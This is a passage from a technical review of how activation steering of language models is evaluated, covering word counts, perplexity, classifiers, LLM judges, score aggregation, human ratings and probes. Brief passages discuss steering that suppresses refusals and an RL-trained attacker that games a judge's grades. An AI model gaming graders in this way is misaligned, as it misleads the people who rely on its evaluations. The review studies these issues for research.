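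The test has its own limits. A quarter of 50 examples is only about a dozen, so a difference of 0.01 means little. GPT-4 also wrote the continuations, and Llama 2 might never write anything like them. A vector could change the model's preference between two supplied texts without changing what it writes.

Later researchers adopted some of these requirements more than others. Free writing is now common, and *Don't Lose Focus* describes open-ended generation with an LLM judge as the standard setting for activation steering. The requirement to consider likelihoods has had less influence. *AxBench*, for example, grades only the text that the model produces. Sampling several responses to each prompt partly makes up for this, and *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* samples three. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) still uses multiple-choice tests to measure both the target behaviour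 and the model's general abilities.

### Word counts and other fixed rules

The simplest way to score free text is to count words. Pres and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which Turner and colleagues steered a model toward weddings and counted nine words, including "bride", "married" and "honeymoon". Such counts are exact but can be misleading. A paragraph about vows at the altar could score zero, while a reply that repeats "wedding" until it reaches the length limit would score very well. Abstract behaviours such as corrigibility have no obvious word list. When two topics do have lists, a longer or better list makes its topic look easier to steer.

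Fixed rules are more useful for finding damage to the text. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) measures the share of four-word sequences that repeat within a reply. In long conversations with Llama-3.3-70B, this share rose from about 4 to 18 per cent by the ninth turn under one steering method. It stayed stable under another, a difference that a test of single replies would have missed.

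Another common measure is perplexity, which reflects how predictable a text is to a second language model. A perplexity of 20 means each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely options. Garbled text usually has a high perplexity, but repetitive text can have a very low one because the next word is easy to guess after "match match match".

Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, encountered this problem with diffusion language models, which fill in a whole text over many passes instead of writing from left to right. One of their methods reduced the perplexity of LLaDA's text from 7.1 to 5.1, which would normally suggest an improvement, but an LLM judge's fluency rating fell from 3.56 to 2.64 out of 5.

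Across all settings for LLaDA, perplexity correlated only weakly with the judge's ratings (0.21), and in the wrong direction. The share of distinct two-word sequences, a simple check for repetition, had a correlation of 0.93. On another model, MDLM, perplexity tracked fluency well, while the repetition check had almost no relationship with it. A measure that detects the damage in one model may therefore miss it in another.

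### Attribute classifiers

Attribute classifiers can recognise a topic or tone without a fixed word list. Steering research adopted them from controlled text generation, an older field with the same aim. *Plug and Play Language Models* (PPLM; Dathathri et al., 2019) used the gradients of a small attribute model to shift GPT-2's activations toward a topic or sentiment. *GeDi* (Krause et al., 2020) reweighted next-token probabilities with a smaller model trained to write text both with and without the attribute. *DExperts* (Liu et al., 2021) combined the main model's logits with those of an "expert" trained on desirable text and an "anti-expert" trained on undesirable text.

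Researchers often graded outputs with a classifier and measured fluency with perplexity. The grading classifier should be separate from any classifier used for steering. Otherwise, the method can score well by producing text that the classifier gets wrong.

Zhou and colleagues still use this combination, with separate classifiers for positive sentiment, sport and formality. They report each classifier's average confidence that the target attribute is present. They prefer this to the share of texts above a threshold, because a threshold can count a rise in confidence from 30 to 55 per cent the same as a rise from 30 to 85. But confidence doesn't measure how strongly a text shows the attribute, so a classifier can give 99 per cent confidence to a text that is only slightly formal.

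A more serious problem is that classifiers are trained on ordinary writing, but strong steering produces text that isn't ordinary. Zhou and colleagues' topic classifier was trained on news articles. When they steered the model DREAM toward sport with one of their methods, the classifier's confidence averaged 100 per cent. The judge rated the same texts 1.00 out of 5 for fluency, the lowest possible score, which its instructions define as gibberish or near-empty output. Perplexity didn't reveal the problem either, since it was 43, well below their limit of 100.

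Zhou and colleagues' check on the classifiers doesn't rule out this kind of error. The classifiers' confidence, averaged over each setting, had a correlation of at least 0.83 with an LLM judge's labels for all three attributes. But the judge's instructions were to label repetitive or broken text by whatever content it could find, and they gave "match match match" as an example of text about sport. Agreement between the two scores therefore shows that the text contained sport-related words, but doesn't show that it was readable.

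The same classifier can also be used both to build a steering method and to score it. Zhou and colleagues used a formality classifier to sort film reviews into formal and informal, so that they could find features for formality in two of their models. They later used the same classifier to grade the steered text. They point out that the test isn't directly circular, because the reviews and the outputs are different texts. Still, if the classifier wrongly counts long words as formal, the features will probably favour long words, and outputs that contain them will score higher.

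### LLM judges

An LLM judge needs only a description of the target attribute, not training data, so one judge can cover hundreds of targets. This makes judges suitable for a benchmark like *AxBench*, which tests 500 concepts taken from descriptions of SAE features.

Raval and colleagues score traits such as humour and sadness from 0 to 100, while Wu and colleagues use 0, 1 and 2 in *AxBench*. The finer scale can record smaller changes, but only if the judge can reliably tell a 70 from a 75. In both studies the judge explains its reasoning as well as giving a grade. Raval and colleagues found that this made the grades more consistent, and Wu and colleagues found that asking for the explanation first worked much better than asking directly for a number.

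Some researchers use comparisons instead of grades. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), the judge sees a steered and an unsteered answer to the same question and decides which puts more emphasis on a given value, such as social justice. Because judges can favour whichever answer comes first, the researchers randomise the order, run each comparison three times and take the majority verdict. Comparing answers can be easier than grading them, but it doesn't measure the size of the change, so an answer slightly more concerned with social justice gets the same verdict as one that discusses nothing else.

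Wu and colleagues first tried asking for one overall grade. The judge often gave good grades to responses that followed the instruction but didn't contain the concept. They therefore asked for three separate grades:

- The concept grade measures how well the response incorporates the target concept, regardless of grammar or logic.
- The instruction grade measures whether the response is related to the user's request, regardless of how informative it is.
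- The fluency grade measures whether the text reads naturally, regardless of its relevance.

The fluency grade is meant to stop a model from scoring well by producing fragments related to both the concept and the request.

None of the three grades measures accuracy. A fluent bread recipe with the wrong oven temperature can get full marks, because the instruction grade depends only on whether the response is on topic. The benchmark therefore can't detect factual errors caused by steering, although it can detect when steering makes a model change the subject.

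### Combining the grades

Wu and colleagues combine the three grades for each response with the harmonic mean. If the grades are c, i and f:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

The score is 0 if any grade is 0. The table shows possible grades for five responses when the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge and the user asks how to bake bread.

| Response | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
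|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good recipe that never mentions the bridge | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| A fluent essay on the bridge, with no bread | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Fragments such as "dough Golden Gate oven bridge" | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 |
| A clumsily written essay on the bridge that touches on bread | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.2 |
| A recipe built around the bridge, with some awkward phrasing | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 | 1.5 |

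The ordinary mean gives the first four responses the same score. It gives 1.33 even to a model that ignores the steering completely, so it is a poor measure of success. The harmonic mean gives zero to the three responses that fail outright on one grade.

The order of the calculation also affects the score. *AxBench* and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) both compute the harmonic mean for each response and then average the results. Suppose a method produces two responses, with grades of (2, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 2). Each scores 0, so the average is 0. Averaging the grades first would give (1, 1, 2), which has a harmonic mean of 1.2. The method would appear moderately successful, although neither response both included the concept and answered the request.

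With grades of 0, 1 and 2, a response can get only five scores: 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. Methods with the same average can perform very differently. A method that works well but often fails could average 0.9 by scoring 1.5 on 60 per cent of responses and 0 on the rest. A method that is usually mediocre could get the same average by scoring 1 on 90 per cent of responses and 0 on the rest.

Some later studies keep the three grades but combine them differently. *Steerable by Design* (2026) uses the concept grade alone to measure steering and combines the instruction and fluency grades to measure its side effects. This shows whether a weak method fails to produce the concept or produces it but ruins the text. Madsen and colleagues use two grades, one for the concept and one for quality. Their model continues an opening passage instead of following a request, so they tell the judge to grade only the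 continuation. Otherwise, the model could get credit for a concept that was already in the opening.

Researchers must also choose which steering factor to score. Wu and colleagues use five of each concept's ten instructions to choose the best factor, then report its score on the other five. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) instead reports each concept's highest combined score across all the factors. Without a fresh set of responses, luck inflates that score. Suppose two factors both have a true score of 1.0, but each test is equally likely to give 0.9 or 1.1. The higher of the two results will average 1.05, and the overestimate grows as more factors are tried.

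### Joint success rates

A joint success rate, the share of responses that both show the target behaviour and remain coherent, is easier to interpret than an average of harmonic means. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* calculates it from two values for each response, M for the behaviour and Q for coherence, each 1 for yes and 0 for no:

success rate when inducing a behaviour = average of M × Q

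success rate when suppressing a behaviour = average of (1 − M) × Q

The second formula prevents a method from scoring well by breaking the model. Gibberish contains no refusals, so without Q, a vector that destroyed the model's ability to write would get a perfect score for suppressing refusal. The researchers report the share of incoherent responses separately. With Qwen2.5-3B, this showed that damaged text caused some of the decline in success at higher settings.

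Two methods with the same *AxBench* score can have very different joint success rates. Suppose one method produces six perfect responses out of ten and four that omit the concept, while another produces ten responses each graded (2, 1, 1). Both average 1.2 on *AxBench*. The first has a joint success rate of 60 per cent. The second has a rate of 100 per cent if a fluency grade of 1 counts as coherent, and 0 per cent if a grade of 2 is required.

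In the refusal study, the judge labels each response "Yes", "No" or "Invalid". One passage of its instructions limits "Invalid" to severe repetition and substantial incoherence, but an earlier passage also includes responses with no meaningful answer. Under the broader definition, the judge could label a short refusal invalid even when refusal is the goal, because it contains no relevant information. When the goal is to suppress refusal, a fluent but off-topic reply counts as a success under the narrower definition and a failure under the broader one.

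Multiplying two separate success rates can give a different result from a joint rate, which is the share of outputs that meet both criteria. Tests on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, often multiply separate rates. One fine-tuned judge assesses whether answers are true and another assesses whether they are informative, since a model could avoid falsehoods by saying nothing. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) multiplies the two percentages. Its unsteered model was truthful 66.83 per cent of the time and informative 99.51 per cent of the time, for a score of 66.50.

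Multiplying the two rates does no harm here because nearly all the answers were informative, so the true joint rate must be between 66.34 and 66.83 per cent. But if 60 per cent of answers were truthful and 60 per cent were informative, the product would be 36 per cent, while the share that were both could be anywhere from 20 to 60 per cent. Steering that makes a model more cautious could easily produce this kind of result, with many answers that are true only because they give no information.

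### Errors by the judge

All these scores depend on the judge being right. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) warns that high steering factors often produce degenerate text, which a judge can mistake for the target behaviour, for example by counting nonsense as hallucination. The researchers added a second grade for quality to guard against this.

The size of such errors depends on two rates. The true positive rate is how often the judge recognises the behaviour when it is present, and the false positive rate is how often it reports the behaviour when it is absent. If the true share of successes is p, the judge will report:

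reported share = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

If a judge has a true positive rate of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 20 per cent, and steering raises the true share of successes from 20 to 80 per cent, the measured share will rise from 34 to 76 per cent. The measured effect is 42 percentage points instead of 60, but anyone who knows the two rates can recover the true figures.

Judge errors are a bigger problem when their rate changes with steering. Suppose the behaviour never occurs, with or without steering, but the judge wrongly reports it in 5 per cent of normal texts and 30 per cent of garbled ones. A vector that garbles every text will then appear to raise the behaviour by 25 percentage points. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that most evaluations either treat the judge's verdicts as true or correct them with rules of thumb. It proposes including the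 two error rates in the estimate and letting them differ between groups of outputs. For steering, it would make sense to measure these rates separately for weak and strong steering factors.

Error rates can also differ by attribute. Human reviewers accepted 99 per cent of the "formal" labels given by Zhou and colleagues' judge, but only 55 per cent of its "informal" ones. The judge therefore measures steering toward formality much more reliably than steering away from it.

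Judges can also be too insensitive to what a text says. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges keep their verdict after an edit that doesn't affect the quality being judged, and whether they change it after a small edit that does. The most stable judges scored 0.945 on the first test but only 0.319 on the second. The study wasn't about steering, but the result suggests that a judge could grade very consistently and still miss a subtle effect. Getting the same grade again, or from a second judge, is therefore weak evidence that the grade is right.

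Researchers often change the judge while keeping the benchmark's name. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o mini. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses the same three grades with Qwen2.5-32B, and *Steerable by Design* uses GPT-5.6 Luna. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* also rewrites the instructions to suit complete responses instead of fragments. A 0.8 in one of these papers may not mean the same as a 0.8 in another, even for the same model and concept. Comparisons within a paper are safer because the same judge scores every method.

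Gao and colleagues take the median grade from three judges. Using several judges can help, but how much depends on whether they make different mistakes. If all three count nonsense as hallucination, the median grade will contain the same error. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), an audit of eight judges, therefore measures how strongly the judges' errors are correlated, along with their accuracy, sensitivity to the order of answers and other properties.

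Even within one paper, the grading may favour some methods over others. In *AxBench*, GPT-4o mini wrote the examples of each concept used to train several of the methods, and it also graded the results. Fine-tuning on those examples teaches a model to write like GPT-4o mini, which may raise its scores when GPT-4o mini is the judge. The instructions for writing the steering prompts also ask for the concept to appear even if it "seems out of context", which suits a concept grade that ignores logic. Wu and colleagues don't measure how much either of these affects the scores.

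The usual error bars don't account for these problems. Yang and colleagues, who reuse the *AxBench* grades and the same judge, compute intervals by resampling the concepts 5,000 times. They note that these intervals reflect the choice of concepts but not the uncertainty from generating and judging the text. To rely less on the judge, they add established task benchmarks and fixed rules where they can.

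A system trained directly on a judge's grades is more likely to game them, because any text that fools the judge earns a reward. *Steerable by Design* includes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to remove a concept from a model's replies. The attacker's rewards come from a smaller judge, while all the reported scores come from GPT-5.6 Luna, so tricks that work only on the smaller judge don't affect the results. The two judges aren't fully independent, though, because the researchers trained the smaller one on GPT-5.6 Luna's ratings, and it may have learned to make some of the same mistakes.

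## What do human judgments add?

In research on steering, people grade steered text, check whether an automatic judge grades it correctly, and try to steer models themselves. Human grading is the most direct replacement for an LLM judge, but few steering papers rely on it for their main result.

### Grading steered text

Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) are an exception. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, they steered a version of Llama-3-8B toward six emotions at eight strengths, from 0 to 0.35, and collected ratings from 190 people. Each person read the outputs for one prompt in random order and rated every text from 0 to 7 on all six emotions and on how easy it was to understand.

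The average rating for disgust rose from 0.75 with no steering to 4.86 at the highest strength, and the rating for fear rose from 0.85 to 4.80. The rating for joy peaked at 4.63 and then fell to 3.83 at the highest strength, while the rating for surprise didn't rise.

Readers and an automatic emotion classifier disagreed about how well the anger vector worked. Readers' anger ratings rose from 0.91 to 3.10, but the classifier's anger score (out of 1) rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2, while its disgust score passed 0.5. Anyone relying on the classifier would have concluded that the vector had little effect. Automatic ratings of text quality matched human ratings better, with an average correlation of 0.78, but the correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.99, so in at least one case the automatic ratings barely tracked the human ones.

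Diallo and colleagues overstate slightly when they write that all earlier work on activation steering lacked a human evaluation. For *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), for example, the paper's five authors each compared 200 pairs of texts. But they knew what they hoped to find, and their ratings only supplemented an LLM judge.

Cost is one likely reason. Diallo and colleagues paid £7.50 for a session averaging 65 minutes, so paying 190 people cost about £1,400 before fees. They also discarded 37 responses. The study tested only one model, one method and six targets. *AxBench* scores 2,500 responses for every method, so three human grades per response would take 7,500 judgments per method.

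Smaller studies are cheaper but often can't detect the differences that matter. In *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026), ten annotators rated responses to 50 prompts without knowing which method had produced them. The responses completed the task 84.0 per cent of the time without steering and 85.9 per cent with the researchers' method, DIRECTER. The researchers take this as confirmation that DIRECTER helps, but a single prompt could account for the whole gain, since each makes up 2 percentage points of the score. Adding annotators wouldn't fix this, because they would rate the same 50 prompts.

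Human ratings can also show how large an effect is. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, annotators compared steered and unsteered answers. They chose the steered answer 15 per cent of the time with a simpler method and 33 per cent of the time with one that corrects for side effects. The correction more than doubled the rate, but annotators still didn't choose the steered answer in two thirds of cases.

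### Human answers as the standard

People can do the same task as the model and provide answers for it to match, instead of grading its output. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) uses a task from cognitive psychology in which a person or model sees a reference object and two others, and picks whichever of the two is more similar to the reference, either in size or in kind. The 46 objects are all roughly round and include manufactured things, fruit and vegetables. If the reference is an orange, a grape might be the right answer for kind and a tennis ball for size.

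Studdiford and colleagues compared two kinds of prompt, one with a written instruction and one with worked examples, against difference-in-means vectors, SAE features and task vectors. A task vector is an activation recorded after a series of worked examples and then substituted for the matching activation in a prompt that has no examples.

Studdiford and colleagues calculated two scores, accuracy and alignment. Accuracy is the share of correct choices, which for size are determined by the objects' average diameters. Alignment measures how closely the model's organisation of the objects matches people's. To calculate it, they used about 2,500 choices per method to build a two-dimensional map that places objects close together if the model often judged them similar. They then rotated, shifted and rescaled this map to fit one built from human choices, and calculated the correlation between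 the two. The scores can diverge because, if people asked about size are still influenced slightly by the kind of object, a model that judges strictly by diameter will be more accurate but less like them.

Prompting was more accurate than the other methods on both size and kind. The ranking of the other methods depended on the task. SAE features came second on size, although Studdiford and colleagues could test them on only one model. Difference in means matched or slightly outperformed task vectors on kind.

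The table shows some of the alignment scores. The neutral prompt asks which object is more similar without mentioning size or kind.

| Compared with people judging by | Method | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | Neutral prompt | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Kind | Written instruction | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Kind | Difference in means | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Size | Neutral prompt | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
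| Size | Written instruction | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.34 |

Studdiford and colleagues conclude that prompting is the best method for both accuracy and alignment. Their alignment results support this only for judgments of kind, since they found no reliable advantage for prompting on size. Comparison with the neutral prompt weakens the conclusion further. The models already judged mostly by kind under the neutral prompt, so instructing them to do so added little, and instructing Qwen to judge by size made its map less like the human one. Difference in means scored below the neutral prompt on kind, but the neutral prompt isn't an exact baseline for the vectors, because the inputs used with them had no written instruction.

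### Checking an LLM judge

More often, researchers ask people to label a small sample of outputs and compare their labels with the judge's. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, did this early on. They prompted models to write statements as a given persona, such as a political liberal who wants a larger military, and GPT-4 decided which of two opposing views each statement supported. Crowdworkers labelled 1,200 of these statements. GPT-4's labels matched theirs with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 and an F1 score of 96.3 per cent. (F1 is high only if GPT-4 finds most of the statements that people consider on target and wrongly includes few others.)

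The study's design may have raised these figures. Liu and colleagues left out statements marked as ambiguous, and they asked crowdworkers who disagreed with GPT-4 to write a justification, so agreeing took less work.

Some of the remaining disagreements have no obvious right answer. In one case, the statement was that undocumented immigrants should be able to become citizens, but only after a rigorous background check and a significant fine. GPT-4 attributed it to a supporter of citizenship, while human annotators attributed it to a supporter of stricter enforcement.

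Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, compared an AI judge's scores with human judgments. They steered two models toward six personas, including evil, humorous and sycophantic, and had GPT-4.1 mini score each text from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. Three people then saw pairs of texts and picked the one that showed more of the trait or was more coherent. The people's choices matched the judge's scores in 92.8 per cent of comparisons for traits and 91.7 per cent for coherence, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

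In every pair that people compared, Izawa and colleagues matched a text that the judge had scored above 80 with one that it had scored between 10 and 30. The check therefore shows that the judge can tell strong texts from weak ones, but it doesn't test whether the judge can tell a 60 from a 70. They also used only ten pairs per persona for each score. Even with such large gaps, people disagreed with the judge in a fifth of comparisons about the coherence of texts for the evil persona.

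Agreement was much lower in the human check for *AxBench*, which Yang and colleagues cite to support using the same judge. Five people each graded 30 steered responses. The correlation was 0.57 between people and 0.58 between the judge and people, so the judge could stand in for a person about as well as another person could. However, the human grades were themselves an imprecise standard, since a correlation of 0.57 means that one person's grades account for only about a third of the variation in another's (0.57² = 0.32).

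Broad categories seem easier to agree on than degrees. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* sorts steering into too weak, successful and too strong. Three annotators checked 600 outputs, and their labels matched the automatic ones with a kappa of 0.83. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), the judge and a human agreed 94 per cent of the time on whether text was normal, on-concept or corrupted.

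The number of raters also matters. *MetaSteer* (2026) reports an intraclass correlation of about 0.70 between its judge and one annotator on 50 outputs, where 1 means identical scores and values near 0 mean unrelated scores. With only one annotator, the study can't show whether a second person would have agreed with the first more closely than the judge did.

### What agreement between raters shows

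Raw agreement is the share of outputs that two raters label the same way. It can be high simply because an attribute is rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a person and an LLM judge each check two sets of 100 emails for rudeness. Rude emails are rare in the first set and common in the second.

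| | Rudeness is rare | Rudeness is common |
|---|---|---|
| Both label the email rude | 1 | 46 |
| Only the person does | 4 | 4 |
| Only the judge does | 4 | 4 |
| Neither does | 91 | 46 |
| Raw agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Chance agreement | 90.5% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.16 | 0.84 |

In the first set, each rater labelled 5 per cent of the emails rude. If they had picked those emails at random, they would still have agreed 90.5 per cent of the time (0.05² + 0.95²). Of the nine emails that at least one rater flagged, both flagged one.

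A low kappa doesn't prove that the raters were careless. Zhou and colleagues report a case in which two annotators agreed almost perfectly but had a kappa of about 0, because nearly every text had the same label. There were too few exceptions to test whether the annotators could recognise one.

Successful steering can lower the kappa between annotators. GPT-3.5 nearly always expressed the view that Liu and colleagues requested, and the average kappa between pairs of crowdworkers was only 0.175 for its statements. If steering almost never fails, a random sample contains too few failures to check whether the judge can spot them. Researchers can avoid this by sampling similar numbers of successes and failures.

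A high kappa also does not prove that the labels are right, because raters can share a mistake or influence one another. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the annotators were two of the authors, and they marked whether they agreed with the judge's label, so they saw that label before giving their own.

The choice of raters also affects agreement. Diallo and colleagues admitted only people who could identify the main emotion in at least three of five test passages, which probably made the ratings more consistent but less typical of ordinary readers. Their intraclass correlations, which they calculated for single raters and for the average of ten, were 0.71 to 0.87. Averaging always raises this measure. If single raters have a reliability of 0.3, the average of ten has a reliability of 0.81, even though the individual raters disagree just as much.

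When an attribute is vague, disagreement among readers may not be an error. If half of them find an email warm and the other half find it pushy, the average rating is mild warmth, which nobody perceived.

### Can people reach the output they want?

A text can get excellent ratings even if no ordinary user could have steered the model to produce it. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate two reasons why a user may be disappointed:

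best possible − achieved = (best possible − best the model can produce) + (best the model can produce − achieved)

The first bracket is the producibility gap, and the second is the steerability gap. Suppose the ideal headline for an article is worth 10 to a user, the best one the model can write is worth 9, and the user ends up with one worth 5. The producibility gap is 1 and the steerability gap is 4, so this user would gain much more from a better way to control the current model than from a more capable one.

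Both gaps matter because a model that could write only one headline would have no steerability gap but would be useless for almost everything else.

In practice, nobody knows the best output a model can produce for a given user. Vafa and colleagues therefore have the model generate a text and make that text the user's goal. The producibility gap is then zero, so any remaining distance from the goal is the steerability gap. Other people judge how close the user came, whereas goal-space error uses formulas to measure distance from a target.

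In the language-model part of the study, each model rewrote a news headline in a particular style. Users saw the original headline and the rewritten one, which was the goal, and had five attempts to prompt the same model to turn the original into the goal. They couldn't use words that appeared only in the goal, since they could otherwise have told the model to repeat it. The study had 62 users and 118 goals. Another 70 people gave 2,030 ratings, scoring their satisfaction with the results from 1 (very unsatisfied) to 4 (very satisfied) and judging whether the last attempt was closer to the goal than the first.

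| Model | Average satisfaction (1 to 4) | Very satisfied | Last attempt closer than first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.54 | 15% | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.59 | 21% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.48 | 17% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 2.65 | 17% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.48 | 19% | 42% |
| Overall | 2.54 | 18% | 47% |

Average satisfaction was almost exactly at the midpoint of the scale, and users did no better on their fifth attempt than on their first. The standard errors, about 0.07 for satisfaction and 6 percentage points for improvement, are too large to rank the five models, all of which are now old.

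One user had to turn "What James Gandolfini's Son Learned Last Night" into "Progeny of 'Sopranos' Icon: A Critical Analysis of Michael Gandolfini's Artistic Evolution". The user first asked for something like a sceptical scientific article and got a headline ending in "Artistic Evolution: A Critical Examination", which was quite close. The user then kept adding instructions, including one to be less scientific, and the fifth headline, "A New Voice in Artistic Lineage: Michael Gandolfini Explores Depths of Character", had lost the academic tone.

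Users may fail to reach a text that the model can write, for example because they recognise a style but can't describe it, or because the model interprets their description differently than another person would. Vafa and colleagues found evidence of the second problem in a larger study of ten image generators. In 54 per cent of cases, raters thought the user's first prompt described the goal image better than it described the image the model had produced from it.

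The same prompt can produce different headlines, so even a user who guessed the original prompt might not get the goal. Users could hardly expect to do better than a second headline generated from that prompt, so it would be useful to know how raters would score one. The ban on words from the goal makes the task harder than ordinary use, where someone who wants a "critical analysis" can ask for one. But ordinary users seldom have a finished example of what they want.

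Further attempts may help mostly by giving users more chances to get a good result by luck. In the image study, Vafa and colleagues had a language model rewrite users' first prompts without seeing the goal or any of the results. With the same number of attempts, the model's improvement from first image to best image was 52 per cent as large as the users'. Users did better when they could choose between suggested variations of an image instead of rewriting the prompt. With suggestions tuned by reinforcement learning, the last image was closer to the goal than the first 74 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for prompting.

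*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) applies a similar idea to text. The system generates 30 drafts for a prompt and finds up to three directions in which the drafts' activations vary most. Another model gives these directions names such as "Formality" or "Urgency", and the user sets the steering factor for each with a slider. Sixteen people revised texts with the sliders and, separately, by prompting the same model. The sliders reduced the average time per task from 5.7 to 3.2 minutes and the median effort rating from 6 to 2 out of 7. Fifteen of the 16 said they would not have thought to request the same changes in a prompt.

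Participants' median rating of their own success was 6 out of 7 with both sliders and prompting. This is weak evidence that the two methods work equally well, because participants kept revising until they were satisfied before giving their ratings. When asked whether the sliders changed only what their labels described, they gave a median rating of 4.5, where 4 is neutral. Eleven participants preferred the sliders overall and five preferred prompting, a split that could easily be due to chance.

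## What can probes and concept layers tell us about control?

Judges and human raters assess steering after the model has written something. Probes and concept layers let researchers check whether an activation has moved toward a target, such as formality, before any text appears. This is much cheaper than collecting ratings, but the text may not change even when the activation does.

### How a probe reads an attribute

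To train a linear probe for formality, researchers run formal and informal texts through the model, record the activations at one layer and label them 1 or 0. The probe has one weight for each number in the activation. Its reading is the dot product h·w, which means multiplying each number in the activation h by the matching weight in w and adding up the results. The sigmoid function then turns the reading into a probability:

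P(formal) = 1 / (1 + e^(−h·w))

Training adjusts w until these probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible, while the language model's weights stay fixed. Suppose w is (0.6, 0.8). An activation of (2, 1) then has a reading of 2, which gives an 88 per cent probability of formality, and an activation of (−2, −1) has a reading of −2, which gives 12 per cent.

Researchers use probes to support two kinds of claim. The first is that an attribute, such as formality, is present in a model's activations. If the probe classifies new texts correctly, the activations must contain something correlated with formality, although that could be text length if the formal examples were longer. The second is that steering has changed the attribute, and inferring this from a rise in the probe's reading needs much more care.

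### Why the reading can rise without any change in the text

Suppose someone steers with the probe's own direction, scaled to a length of 1. The new reading is:

(h + αw)·w = h·w + α(w·w) = h·w + α

With α = 4, the activation (−2, −1) becomes (0.4, 2.2). The reading rises from −2 to 2, and the probability of formality from 12 to 88 per cent. But adding 4 times any direction of length 1, even a random one, raises the reading along that direction by 4, whatever the model goes on to write, so the increase confirms only that the vector was added.

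Using a different steering vector only partly solves the problem. If v also has a length of 1, the reading rises by α times the cosine of the angle between v and w. A cosine of 0.8 would still give a rise of 3.2. Such overlap is likely when both vectors come from the same examples. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) found this in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* when they compared the directions of their probes and steering vectors. Reading a later layer is a better test because the model has processed the change by then. Still, each layer adds to the activation instead of replacing it, so part of the original vector may remain in the later activation.

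Erramilli (2026), in *ObserverBench*, worked out how far such a reading can mislead an automatic controller, which keeps pushing an activation along one direction until the reading reaches a target. In a linear system, once the reading has reached the target, the true value is still off by:

remaining error = −m₀ − ρê₀

Here m₀ is the true value minus the reading at the start, ê₀ is the initial distance from the reading to the target, and ρ is the proportion by which the true value responds more (or, if negative, less) than the reading to each push. Suppose the reading and the true formality both start at 0, the target is 1, and a push that raises the reading by 1 raises formality by only 0.4. Then ρ is −0.6. The controller stops when the reading reaches 1, but formality is then only 0.4, so the remaining error is 0.6.

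Real models aren't linear, so Erramilli tested the full version of this formula on small transformers trained to output a number. Its predictions correlated with the actual errors at 0.952 and had the right sign in 96 per cent of conditions. These were toy models with an exactly known target, so the test supports the reasoning but can't show how large the error would be for formality in a chatbot.

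### Good detectors can be poor steering vectors

Wu and colleagues tested detection and steering separately in *AxBench*, using the same 500 concepts. They measured detection with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. For example, if two texts with the concept score 5 and 2, and two without it score 3 and 1, the text with the concept scores higher in three of the four with-without pairs, so AUROC is 0.75.

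Each concept had 144 training texts, half of them containing the concept, and about 72 test texts. Some test texts were deliberately made difficult by using a related word in an unrelated sense. The table gives averages over two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models. The steering scores are harmonic means of the judge's three grades, from 0 to 2.

| Method | How it finds a direction | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
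|---|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | Picks a feature by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE-A | Picks a feature by how well it detects | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | Trains a direction to classify | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector | Trains a vector to make example responses more likely | 0.912 | 0.026 |

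ReFT-r1, difference in means and the probe are statistically tied on detection AUROC, but ReFT-r1's steering score is more than five times the probe's. Someone choosing a steering method by AUROC would therefore have no reason to prefer ReFT-r1.

The two SAE rows are the most direct test of whether better detection leads to better steering, because they use the same set of features and differ only in how Wu and colleagues chose among them. Choosing by detection cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs from about 31 to 8 per cent, but steering got slightly worse. A gap between detection and steering is less surprising for an SAE than for the probe, because an SAE uses one vector to detect a feature and another to steer with it, while the probe uses the same direction for both.

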